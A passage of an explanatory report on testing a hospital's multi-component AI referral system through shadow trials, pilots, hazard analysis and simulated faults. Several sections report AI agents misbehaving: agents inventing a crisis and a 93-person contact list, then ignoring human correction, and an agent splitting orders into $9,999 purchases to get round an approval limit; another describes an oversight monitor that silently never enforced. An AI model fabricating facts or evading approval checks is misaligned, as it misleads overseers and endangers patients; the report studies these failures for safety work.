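Shadow runs are still subject to oversight. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, American ethics boards usually give such studies a faster review, but they must still decide whether the system is legally a medical device, and they require an assessment of bias across patient groups.

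Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, wants silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI in medicine. In *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), an Adelaide University press release about the review, she argues that many models fail in real settings and that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. This is a good argument for local testing, but if the law required a silent trial before anyone had defined one, a vendor could comply with a short run and a single ranking score. A mandate would need to specify at least the reference decisions, the number of serious cases and the errors to report. McCradden also co-authored the review and the kidney study below, so the three works are not independent support for her proposal.

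### A fault that offline tests missed

*The silent trial* describes how researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto traced the fall in the ranking score of their model for detecting blocked kidneys. From August to December 2020, they ran the model on 523 kidney ultrasound images from 150 patients as the patients came to the clinic. They checked its predictions against whether each child eventually had surgery for the blockage.

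| Test | Ranking score | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Other kidneys left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent run | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same images, with age and side of kidney added to the model | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same images, with the file format also corrected | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent run, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

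In the first silent run, the model flagged every kidney. A team that counted only missed cases would have recorded a perfect result, which is another reason for the hospital to limit false alarms as well as missed cases.

Almost all of the drop in the score came from a difference in file format. The researchers first suspected a difference in the patients, because the children in the silent run were younger than those in the original data and a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model barely helped. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When they saved the new images as JPEGs and read them in again, the score rose to 0.85, or 0.84 without age and side. The offline test could not have found this problem because it used a random fifth of the same JPEG collection. The fault was in the step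 between the image store and the model, and a multi-component system has many more such steps.

The team had tried several repairs on the first silent dataset, so the 0.85 partly reflects choosing the one that worked best there. To correct for this, they retrained the model and ran it silently again on 711 images from 202 patients. The ranking score recovered to 0.91, but the model wrongly flagged 46% of unobstructed kidneys, compared with 31% offline (last column of the table). A ranking score doesn't depend on where the team sets the threshold, so it can return to its old value even when the alarms the clinic would receive become much less useful.

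Some of the reassuring results also come from very small groups. The study reports that the final model caught 100% of obstructed kidneys in girls, and presents the subgroup results as support for the model's safety. The second silent dataset contained only six such images. By the exact bound from the previous section, six out of six supports a true rate of at least 61%. The images were also not independent, because many children had several scans. The 75 images of obstructed kidneys came from 28 patients, and even a perfect result on 28 patients would only support a true rate of at least about 90%.

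The team also asked families about the tool during the silent period. Of the 44 who answered, 68% supported using AI in their child's care. The others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or said they knew too little about AI. The team used these answers when designing the interface for the next stage.

### A monitor that raised no alarms

A shadow run can also test a safeguard. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, built a monitor for a working system of language-model agents. It reads the agents' reports and looks for errors that the agents have turned into plausible text. In one past failure, an agent received an error page and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" that did not exist. Five fixed rules first scan each report, and a language model examines the report only if a rule fires. The language model has to quote its evidence word for word, and the program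 discards any finding whose evidence does not appear in the report.

On its first run in shadow mode, at the end of June 2026, the monitor raised a false alarm about star ratings that about ten sources repeat for good reason. In live use, that alarm would have returned every day, lowered the system's quality scores and made real warnings easy to miss. Wu fixed the rule the same day. The registered shadow window began the next day and lasted 26 days, with no alarms.

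If the days are independent, the exact bound for 26 quiet days means the true share of days with an alarm is at most about 11%. The monitor could therefore still raise an alarm on one day in nine, or about 40 days a year. But the days are probably not independent, because the same jobs process the same sources every day. A month of similar days is also weak evidence of what would happen in a month when a source changes its layout.

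The 11% limits how often the monitor raises an alert, but not how often it misses an error, because a day with no errors and a day with an undetected error look the same in the log. In offline tests, the rules caught all six past failures that Wu had designed them for and none of four new kinds of failure. Four misses in four attempts are compatible with a true detection rate of up to 53%, but they give no reason to rely on the monitor to catch anything new. The language model in the second layer might recognise new failures, but in normal operation it never receives a report that the fixed rules have passed.

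Before reading the shadow data, Wu wrote down three conditions for taking the monitor out of shadow mode: it had to have no unfixed pattern of false alarms, cost almost nothing on quiet days, and have either caught at least one real error or completed a window without alarms. A disconnected monitor would meet all three. Wu accepts that the monitor's value was unproven but argues that promotion was still reasonable, because one setting would return it to shadow mode and waiting indefinitely for a real error is a bias of its own. This is fair for a monitor whose alarms only lower a score and notify a person. The hospital's checker is different, because staff would relax their own checks if they believed it was working. Its twenty-six days without objecting to a booking should not count in its favour until it has caught bookings that the hospital knows to be wrong.

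Before switching the monitor from shadow mode to enforcement, Wu found that the program never read the setting that was supposed to turn enforcement on. Wu also found that the monitor's own automated tests had been writing invented failures into its log for about two months. On the first day of enforcement, an audit showed that the program added alarms to the list only after it had calculated the scores, so the alarms could not have changed anything. An agreement rate or a count of clean days would not have exposed these faults.

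Twelve recorded days of enforcement followed, again with no alarms. The share of alarms that were correct was therefore zero divided by zero, which Wu's rules required the report to call undefined. Wu says the live data cannot show whether the monitor had nothing to catch or was unable to catch anything. On 18 August, a person reading a routine report noticed that the system had invented a reliability label for one source and upgraded another. The monitor's rules could not detect either error, and Wu added a sixth rule the same day.

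The evidence from one run is limited. Wu also designed the system, built the monitor with the help of an AI model, and judged the results. But the report includes all the unfavourable numbers, probably partly because of preregistration. The hospital could copy the method with little effort by dating and signing its pass conditions before anyone opens the log, but it should choose stricter conditions than Wu did.

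### Doctronic's comparison with clinicians

The American company Doctronic runs an online medical service in which more than 100 language-model agents take a patient's history, propose diagnoses and write a plan. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared the service with clinicians on 500 consecutive urgent-care visits from the first week of March 2025. For each patient, the AI wrote its notes before a clinician held a video visit.

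| What had to match | Visits that matched | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's first diagnosis and the clinician's | 405 of 500 | 81% |
| Any of the AI's top four diagnoses and the clinician's | 477 of 500 | 95.4% |
| Treatment plans, judged compatible | 496 of 500 | 99.2% |

The system can therefore disagree with clinicians on nearly one diagnosis in five but almost never on treatment. This is partly because different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment. If one note lists a viral infection and the other viral pharyngitis, the advice to the patient may be the same. The rest of the gap comes from the looser criterion for plans. A language model judged both, but diagnoses had to correspond, allowing for synonyms, while plans only had to be consistent and safe. A separate rating of how similar the two sets of notes were averaged 6.1 out of 10. Interpreting the 99.2% would require knowing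 how often the same judge calls two clinicians' plans compatible, or a clinician's plan and a standard leaflet. The hospital also has to decide how strictly to define a match for bookings, because "same week" will produce a much higher agreement rate than "same day".

The clinicians received the AI's notes before the visit and could use them, so the comparison was not a true shadow run, and agreement may partly measure copying. Suppose clinicians adopt the AI's diagnosis without further thought in a share *d* of visits, and would otherwise agree with it at a rate *a*. The observed agreement is then *d* + (1 − *d*) × *a*. If *a* is 75% and *d* is 24%, the result is 81%, the same as the study found. The data are not enough to determine whether this happened. In the Toronto study, the clinicians did not see the AI's output, so they could not have copied it.

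A physician reviewed the visits in which the first diagnoses differed. The paper counts 97 of these, although 405 matches out of 500 would leave 95. The physician preferred the AI's notes in 35 cases and the clinician's in 9, judged the diagnoses to be the same in 36, and could not decide in 17. Counting the 36 as matches would raise agreement on diagnosis to about 88%. The abstract describes all 53 cases without a preference as equivalent, which overstates the result for the 17 undecided ones. The physician could also recognise the AI's notes by their style. Nobody reviewed the matching visits in the same way, so this review could not reveal errors that the AI and the clinician shared.

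Although all the authors belong to Doctronic's research group, their figures make it plausible that the system produces sensible plans for sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, the most common conditions in the sample. Because the study compared only the final notes, it cannot show which of the 100 agents caused a disagreement.

The company then used these results to support a different task. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, lets the AI renew existing prescriptions. The company's proposal cites the urgent-care study as evidence of the AI's accuracy. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the same data convinced Doctronic's founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely, and impressed the state. But urgent-care visits, where the task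 is to choose a treatment for a new problem such as a sore throat, contain little information about whether the AI would notice that a patient should no longer take a drug she has used for six years.

### Physician review as a second gate in Utah

Utah's pilot started with more safeguards than the evidence from urgent care alone would have justified. The agreement covers prescription renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days and excludes new prescriptions and changes of treatment. In the first phase, a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, according to a letter from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). This phase is already a pilot because patients receive the drugs, even though the AI cannot act alone.

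According to Medical Economics (2026), physicians must review the first 250 renewal decisions in each drug class before the AI may leave that phase and handle later renewals in that class by itself. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

The agreement requires separate agreement rates for the renewals that the AI accepts and those it denies. Fierce Healthcare gives the results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. It declined the other 28%, and physicians agreed with 69% of the refusals that they reviewed on clinical grounds. If that last rate holds for all refusals, 1,000 requests would divide as follows:

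| | Physician agrees | Physician disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI declines | 193 | 87 | 280 |

Overall agreement would be 85%, but the two kinds of disagreement have very different consequences. In 87 cases, a patient would have waited for a doctor unnecessarily. In another 65, the AI would have renewed a drug when the first physician wanted more information.

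A second physician reviewed the 65 disputed renewals and usually agreed with the AI. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals, leaving about 22 that neither physician found appropriate. The 97% is generous because only disputed renewals got a second review, which could turn an objection into an approval but not the reverse. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 undisputed renewals and objected to 2% of them, there would be 13 more doubtful cases. The physicians work for Doctronic and judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not know about a new symptom if the AI failed to ask about it. The state has begun an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also discusses whether the pilot should require access to the health record held by the patient's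 usual provider.

If the AI makes no serious error in 250 reviewed decisions, the true rate of such errors is probably below 1.2%. But as with urgent referrals, only some cases give the AI a chance to make the dangerous mistake. If one request in 25 should be refused, the 250 decisions would include about ten of these, and an AI that refused all ten could still be missing up to 26% of such requests. The risk within a drug class can also be concentrated in one drug that few patients take.

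The required number of reviews also needs a pass mark. Otherwise, the system could advance to the next phase whatever the reviews found. The agreement obliges Doctronic to report performance benchmarks for each phase, and the state can end the arrangement at any time. A good benchmark would set a maximum for wrongful renewals, counted separately from other errors. If the error rate stayed the same in the second phase, a 10% sample would catch six or seven of the 65 disputed renewals in every 1,000 requests.

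Meanwhile the system may change. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, since physicians found many refusals too cautious. Doing so would reduce the 87 and could increase the 65. It would also create a new version of the system, so the count of 250 should start again.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, says that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the disagreements between the AI and its physicians as no more than a minor-to-moderate risk. Since a physician had approved every renewal, the absence of incidents is evidence about the AI and the physician together. The state could not yet say much about benefits because it planned to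 measure most of them in later phases.

### What a shadow run cannot observe

*AI as an intervention* argues that developers should judge a medical AI by its effect on patients, as they would a drug. A silent trial can help if it measures a proxy that correlates with that effect. For the hospital, agreement on urgency is such a proxy, because the real aim is to get sick patients care in time. But the correlation may not hold once people see and respond to the outputs.

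Consider 100 urgent patients, of whom the system marks 40 as routine, as in the hospital's log. In a pilot with staff review, staff correct a share *c* of these 40 errors. They may also wrongly overrule the system on a share *o* of the 60 it got right. The number of urgent patients who wait too long is

*M* = 40 × (1 − *c*) + 60 × *o*

If staff correct 90% of the errors and never overrule a right answer, *M* is 4. If they trust the screen and correct only 30%, and dismiss one in ten correct warnings because they have seen too many false ones, *M* is 34. The shadow log would be the same in both cases because it contains neither *c* nor *o*, so the hospital has to measure them in tests of its human review.

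The work that a model's outputs create is also easy to miss in a silent run, because nobody has to do it. In the second silent run in Toronto, the kidney model flagged about 366 of 711 images, and only about 73 of these showed an obstructed kidney. The four false alarms for every true one created no work, since no clinician saw them. In the clinic, someone would have to decide what to do about the flagged scans, which were about half of the total. The tool might still be worthwhile, because its purpose is to spare children invasive tests and it would leave more than half of the unobstructed kidneys unflagged. But a silent run can't show whether staff would use the time saved on the unflagged children for the flagged ones.

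A live service may also attract different cases. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many Utah patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. A shadow run on the requests that doctors' offices used to receive would not have included this demand. Some people may also try to trick a live system into giving them a drug, which they have no reason to try when its answers only go to a log. The state reports on its status page that an outside test found possible weaknesses under this kind of use. It also says there that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances.

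Some effects of the system's actions take months to appear. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Each renewal could look correct to the physician who reviews it. The harm would come from patients no longer making appointments at which a doctor might have changed the drug. During a shadow run they would still make those appointments, so even a very long run would miss the effect. The board's letter gives no figures for how often this happens, but the mechanism is credible, and the state could measure the effect by following patients whose drugs the AI has renewed several times.

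Measuring the same thing in shadow and live runs could show how well shadow results predict live ones, but this seldom happens. In the Roblox search example, the shadow test measured speed and failures, while the live test measured how much people played. Wu did count alarms in both modes, but got zero each time. Medicine has few live results to compare with. HealthDay (2026) reports an analysis by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States. Only 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated three devices for clinical effectiveness.

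During the pilot, the hospital could pick a small random share of referrals for which a clinician records an urgency before seeing the system's answer. The agreement rate on these referrals would be comparable with the rate from the shadow log. The difference between this rate and the rate for the rest of the pilot would show how much seeing the system's answer changes clinicians' decisions. If clinicians agree with the system on 97% of referrals when they answer first and on 99.5% when they answer second, the extra agreement comes from seeing the output, and the hospital should check whether it includes any urgent patients the system missed.

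## Experiments on failures between components

A shadow run can show that the hospital's system misses urgent patients without showing why, and some misses may not be any single component's fault. Suppose a general practitioner writes that a patient has been hoarse for six weeks, probably from reflux, and adds that she would like to rule out cancer. The reading component's specification asks for symptoms, duration and likely diagnosis, so it outputs "hoarseness, six weeks, reflux" and omits the request to rule out cancer. The urgency component rates this as routine, which is right for six weeks of reflux. The checker, built on the same language model, compares the rating with the extracted facts, finds them consistent and passes the booking. The patient, who may have cancer, then waits for months even though every component met its specification.

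The two reports by Reid and colleagues describe how such failures arise. They deal mainly with agents that choose their own steps, whereas the hospital's components run in a fixed order. But Reid and colleagues noted in 2025 that fixed sequences can also pass errors from one component to the next. Many of the cases in the 2025 report are invented illustrations, so evidence of how often these failures happen has to come from experiments.

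### What a handoff loses

In one of the invented cases, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The next agent orders materials for 105,000 units, another rearranges the factory, and a fourth books trucks. The later agents have no reason to question the number because they receive it without any information about how the first agent obtained it. Similarly, "reflux" was a guess in the letter, but the urgency component receives it as a diagnosis.

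Two components can also use the same word to mean different things. In another illustration from the 2025 report, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it will not fail at its current load. A second agent takes this to mean that the problem is over and tells residents to use power normally, which overloads the substation. In the hospital, "soon" could cause a similar misunderstanding if the urgency component uses it to mean two weeks and the booking component uses it to mean two months.

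*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025, cited in Reid et al., 2026) attributes about one in three of the failures it analysed to miscoordination between agents. The agents withheld information, failed to ask for clarification, drifted from the task, or acted differently from their stated reasoning. The one-in-three figure is a share of failures, not of all tasks. If a system fails on 6% of its tasks and the same share applies, miscoordination would account for failures on about 2% of tasks, and better handoffs would not prevent the failures on the other 4%.

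The main remedy in the 2026 report is a structured handoff, which replaces free text with a form that has fixed fields. In the report's example, a travel assistant asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney. The free-text request omits the departure airport, and the booking agent guesses wrong. With a form, the departure airport field is empty, so the booking agent stops and asks. This works only if an empty field makes the receiving component stop. In the hospital's earlier problem with symptom duration, the urgency component instead treated an empty field as meaning that nothing had changed.

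A form also leaves out whatever its designer did not foresee. The reading component dropped the doctor's worry about cancer because the form had no field for it. The hospital could add a field, but the next important remark may be about something else. A safer design sends the original letter along with the form. Reid and colleagues found in consultations with industry that some tightly controlled systems already pass on the full original context, which leaves little room for miscommunication.

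However, sending more text increases the risk of disclosing it to the wrong person. The 2026 report cites research in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of summaries of multi-party meetings, even though they were explicitly told to protect it. The hospital should therefore process each referral in a separate context, so that one patient's letter cannot appear in another's booking.

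### An experiment with a planner, an executor and a critic

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured how answers change as they pass through three language models in a row. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered after seeing the proposal, and a critic gave the final answer. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model (version 3.5 in one part of the paper and 4 in another) on 673 code, logic and school-exam questions.

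In the simple version, each model received the question and the current answer and returned one letter. In the structured version, the program validated each output and passed it on in a consistent format, and the critic saw both earlier answers. The 127 code questions gave the most striking results:

| Planner, executor, critic | Critic's model working alone | Simple handoff | Structured handoff |
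|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | 69% | 73% | 89% |
| Claude, Claude, Claude | 54% | 61% | 98% |
| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | 69% | 72% | 98% |
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | 99% | 99% | 99% |

With the simple handoff, each arrangement scored little or no better than its last model alone. Gemini by itself answered 126 of the 127 questions correctly, but two copies of Gemini followed by GPT-4o answered only 91 correctly. A weak checker can therefore replace right answers with wrong ones, as well as miss errors. The same arrangement lost much less on the other two question sets, about one percentage point on the exams and six on logic.

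The structured handoff recovered nearly all the lost answers on code, but the experiment does not show why. The critic had more information, and validation may have saved answers that the simple version recorded in an unusable form. Better reasoning alone is unlikely to explain how three copies of one Claude model went from 61% to 98%. On the logic questions, the structured handoff changed the score by less than four points in every arrangement, and on the exam questions it made two arrangements slightly worse.

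Several components sometimes did much better than one. On the exam questions, GPT-4o scored 44% alone, 57% as three copies with the simple handoff and 77% with the structured one. But Gemini scored 92% alone, and three copies with the structured handoff got only three more of the 263 questions right. The hospital should therefore compare its four-component system with a single strong model that reads the whole letter. If the single model does equally well, the hospital could use it and avoid most of the handoffs.

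Barrak also attributes each wrong final answer to one of the three models. The error is the critic's if it changed a right answer from the executor to a wrong one. It is the executor's if the executor did the same to a right answer from the planner and the critic did not restore it. If all three were wrong, the error is the planner's. According to the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, the study found that a flawed first plan was the largest predictor of failure and that later models repaired only a small fraction of earlier errors. This way of attributing errors may exaggerate the planner's role, because the planner's errors include questions that the other two models would have got wrong on their own.

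The hospital could use a better version of this method on the 40 urgent referrals that its system marked routine. A clinician would check whether the decisive fact in each referral reached the urgency component. If it did not, staff would add the fact by hand and run the component again. The handoff caused the miss if the rating changes to urgent, but if it stays routine, repairing the handoff would not have helped that patient. The exercise needs only the 40 existing letters and would guide repairs better than Barrak's percentages, which come from older models answering exam-style questions.

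### Shared blind spots and false agreement

The checker fails in the hoarse patient's case because it sees only the three extracted facts, and a patient with ordinary reflux and no suspicion of cancer would produce the same three. Whichever model it uses, the checker needs the letter to distinguish the two patients. Even with the letter, a checker built on the same model as the reading component may miss the same phrase.

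Different models may share blind spots too, because developers train them on overlapping data by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), which the 2026 report cites, evaluated more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a question with four options would match a third of the time.

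The 60% figure covers only cases in which both models are wrong. It does not measure how often that happens, so it is not the share of errors that a second model would miss. When there are only two possible answers, such as urgent and routine, two wrong answers always match. The figure therefore cannot replace a test of the checker on the urgency component's own errors.

Adding more checkers and taking a vote has the same weakness. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses 2.8%. But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot all three share, the vote misses about 5.8%. Adding more checkers with that blind spot could not bring the rate below 5%.

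Components can also agree because they have seen one another's answers. The 2026 report cites experiments in which models moved towards the apparent majority view even when it was wrong, which it calls conformity bias. Its suggested controls include hiding the other answers until each model has given its own, changing the order in which models contribute, and adding a model whose task is to dissent. In the hospital, the checker should assign an urgency from the letter before it sees the urgency component's rating.

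Using a different model for the checker should also reduce the overlap, but the hospital would have to maintain and retest two models. To find out whether this is worthwhile, it could give both versions of the checker the original letters for the 40 missed patients. If the current model catches 10 and the alternative catches 25, there is a strong case for using the alternative. If both catch the same 10, changing the model has not reduced the overlap.

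### An observed case: the 93-person contact list

In the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, AI agents share files and a group chat. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues describes an incident there in mid-2025, when four agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up, the Claude agent created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list of 93 people.

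From then on, agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. They searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A Claude Opus agent tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. Each agent had spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

Reid and colleagues use the case to illustrate drift, in which a group of components' shared assumptions move away from the facts. A single incident among experimental agents, all of them now old, is weak evidence of how often drift occurs, but it gives a concrete reason to doubt two common safeguards. The error spread even though the agents used models from different companies. Human correction did not stop it either, because the file and the agents' stored memories kept reintroducing the false belief.

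The hospital's system could drift if it writes to a record it later reads. Suppose it files the hoarse patient's referral as "reflux, no concerning features". Three months later the doctor writes again, and the reading component combines the new letter with the filed summary. The system's omission now looks like an earlier clinical finding. A shadow run would not reveal this if its outputs stay out of the patient record. The remedy is to label every entry with its origin and stop the system from treating its own summaries as evidence unless a clinician has confirmed them.

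### Hazard analysis of the interactions

Before testing, the hospital can look for dangerous interactions on paper. A common method, failure mode and effects analysis, lists the ways each component can fail and what would follow. It works well for failures such as a crash or a misread date, but it would probably miss the problem with the hoarse patient, because no component failed in that case.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm instead. It treats safety as a problem of control, and asks how each part of a system, including the people, could give an instruction that is dangerous in its context. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. For the hospital, the steps would be as follows:

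1. Name the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that rule the hazards out. The loss is serious harm from delayed care. The hazard is that an urgent patient has a routine appointment and nobody knows. One constraint forbids that state, and another says that if it occurs, staff must find and correct it within two days.
2. Draw the control structure, which records who or what can direct each part of the system and what information comes back. The checker can hold a booking, for example, and a clerk can release it.
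3. For every such action, ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen. These explanations are called loss scenarios.

STPA considers four ways in which an action can be unsafe. For the checker's power to hold a booking, they might look like this:

| Way of being unsafe | Example in the referral system |
|---|---|
| The action does not happen when needed | The checker passes the hoarse patient's routine booking |
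| The action happens when it does harm | The checker holds an urgent booking over a misspelt name, and the slot goes to someone else |
| The action comes too early, too late or out of order | The checker holds the booking after the patient has received a routine appointment |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The hold expires over the weekend and the booking goes through |

The failure in the third row could occur because the checker runs every hour, while the booking component sends appointments within a minute. Testing the checker on stored cases would not reveal this, since both components work correctly and only their timing conflicts. Carlucci and colleagues raised a similar concern that monitoring could lag 30 minutes behind their coding agent, which acts much faster.

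They also examined companies' published safety frameworks for missing responsibilities. The frameworks named someone who could widen an AI system's deployment but nobody who could narrow it. The analysis used only public documents, so the companies may still have such a person. The hospital can check directly who may take a specialty out of its own pilot on a Friday evening.

STPA produces possible scenarios but no evidence of how likely they are. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. The hospital could have two small groups, one including a booking clerk and the other a referring doctor, work separately and then combine their lists. It can then test the scenarios in a simulation.

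### Simulating the whole system

Reid and colleagues recommend simulating the components in the configuration the organisation will deploy. The hospital would therefore connect all four components with their intended instructions, permissions and safeguards, and give them a made-up calendar that fills as they book. Simulated patients would cancel, miss appointments or be referred again. Staff could change one condition at a time, for instance by doubling referrals or closing a clinic for a week.

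A simulation can reveal conflicts that develop over many rounds. In another illustration from the 2025 report, one agent is meant to keep products in stock and another to save cash. The second agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Each agent improves its own measure while the company loses money. In the hospital, a developer might adjust the urgency component to avoid missed patients and the booking component to avoid empty slots. The urgency component would then mark more patients urgent, the booking component would fill the urgent slots early, and the patients who most needed those slots might find none left.

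#### Repeated runs

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so one run per scenario is not enough. If a particular letter leads to a wrong booking in 2% of runs, it takes 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

Repeated runs also help explain past errors. The system missed 40 of 100 urgent patients in one pass through the log. It may always miss the same 40 letters, or it may have a 40% chance of missing each urgent letter. Running each letter twice and keeping the more urgent rating would change nothing in the first case, but in the second it would cut the miss rate to 16% if the runs are independent. The hospital can find out which case is closer to the truth by running each of the 100 letters ten times. Those 1,000 runs would still cover only 100 letters, so they wouldn't show how the system handles kinds of letters that are absent from the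 log.

The same test should include small changes of wording. The 2025 report recommends rephrasing the components' instructions without changing their meaning, because such details can affect how the whole system behaves. If a trivial rewording doubles the number of missed patients, the hospital should not expect the pilot to repeat a good simulated result.

#### The safety factor

The proposal to multiply a simulated failure rate by a safety factor *n* has a weak basis. The 2025 report cites no study to support it and suggests no values for *n*. Engineers can base a safety factor for a steel beam on many tests of how steel breaks, but nobody has a comparable record of simulated and real failure rates for systems of language models.

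In the Toronto kidney study, the model's false-alarm rate more than tripled between the offline test and the first silent run, while its miss rate fell to zero. No single value of *n* would have predicted both changes. Although the study started from an offline test rather than a simulation, the step from prepared conditions to real ones is similar.

The formula also gives an estimate of zero whenever a simulation has no failures, because zero times any factor is zero. In that case, the hospital should multiply the upper confidence bound instead, which is 1% if 299 simulated urgent referrals produce no misses. However, no factor can account for failures that the simulation cannot produce, such as the case of the hoarse patient if the simulated doctors never express a worry in passing.

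The formula is more useful in reverse, to find how much worse than the simulation real conditions could be before the miss rate became unacceptable. Suppose the hospital can accept a miss rate of 2% and the simulation gives an upper bound of 0.5%. The pilot would stay within the limit unless real conditions raised the miss rate to more than four times that bound. Clinicians and engineers can discuss whether a fourfold difference is plausible, and the shadow run gives them evidence, at least for urgency. If the simulation predicted a 5% miss rate and the shadow log shows 40%, the difference is already eightfold.

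### Deliberate faults at each handoff

Ordinary simulated runs may never include a rare fault, so testers can insert one and watch what follows. Reid and colleagues suggest corrupted messages, late replies, contradictory results and unavailable components, and recommend measuring whether the whole system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. The hospital could start with one fault at each handoff:

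| Handoff | Deliberate fault | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to reading component | The second page is missing | Ask the practice for the full letter |
| Reading to urgency | The phrase about cancer is missing | Compare the facts with the letter and send the case to a clinician |
| Urgency to booking | The urgency arrives as "2" with no scale | Reject the message |
| Booking to checker | The calendar confirms the booking twice | Keep one booking and report the duplicate |
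| Checker to staff | The checker is switched off | Send no appointment |

Testers should record how far each fault spreads. A missing phrase that a clinician catches within a minute matters much less than one that leads to a booking, a letter to the patient and a misleading entry in the record. The 2025 report also proposes giving the final result to a human manager and measuring how long the manager takes to trace the problem to its origin. A clerk will not trace a fault on a busy morning if it takes an hour to discover that the reading component dropped a phrase.

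With four kinds of fault at each of five handoffs, there are 20 single faults and 160 pairs of faults at different handoffs. Testing each pair 20 times takes 3,200 runs. Testers can reduce this number by using the hazard analysis to select the pairs that could hurt someone, such as a missing phrase while the checker is switched off.

Inserted faults can make a checker look better than it is. When a tester deletes the phrase about cancer, the tester chooses the letter without regard to the model's weaknesses, and a checker that reads the letter may easily notice the omission. When the reading component drops the phrase by itself, the wording probably caused the error, and the same wording may mislead a checker built on the same model. The checker might catch 57 of 60 inserted omissions but only 8 of the 40 natural misses in the log. The first result would show that the alarm works when the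 checker recognises a problem, but the second is much closer to the protection that patients would receive.

### Risks that nobody can list

All these checks start from something the hospital has thought of. One objection is that nobody has thought of the emergent risks, so no list can be complete and no assessor can honestly approve the system. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues finds that this problem already holds back agents with a broad range of action. Conventional risk assessment requires a full description of each new activity, and assessors will not authorise behaviour they cannot describe, so many of these systems never get beyond the experimental stage. The usual solution is to restrict what the system may do until conventional risk assessment can cover it.

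This restriction suits the referral system, which only has to read letters, rate them and book appointments. Those few actions may still lead to a bad outcome in many ways, but the hospital can also monitor outcomes without knowing their causes. A daily search for letters that mention cancer but have a routine appointment would find the hoarse patient whether the fault came from a lost phrase, a shared blind spot or something nobody foresaw. The search should apply a simple text rule to the original letters, so that it does not depend on the components it monitors.

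Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, define emergent behaviour more strictly, as behaviour that nobody can deduce or explain from the individual components. They identify emergent risks by building detailed scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare. A scenario can suggest a risk that component tests would miss, but it cannot show that the risk is likely. Testers may still see emergent behaviour when they run the whole system, even if nobody could have deduced it beforehand.

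The hospital can also estimate how incomplete its list of faults is. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next fault will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of faults seen. If testers have recorded 40 faults and 10 of them are the only example of their kind, the next fault has about a one in four chance of being a new kind, so the hospital should keep testing. If only one of the 40 is the sole example of its kind, further tests of the same sort will find few new kinds. The estimate applies only to the conditions under which the testers found the faults, so the hospital cannot use it to predict what will appear when real patients and doctors respond to the system.

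Only limited live exposure can reveal those responses. General practitioners may learn that the word "cancer" brings an earlier appointment and start using it more freely. Clerks may stop phoning practices about unclear letters because they assume the system has dealt with them. Other hospitals' experience would help, but according to the 2026 report, public databases mostly contain dramatic failures, and organisations tend to keep subtler ones to themselves. The hospital will have to discover some of these problems in its own pilot, which is a reason to keep the pilot small and the harm reversible.

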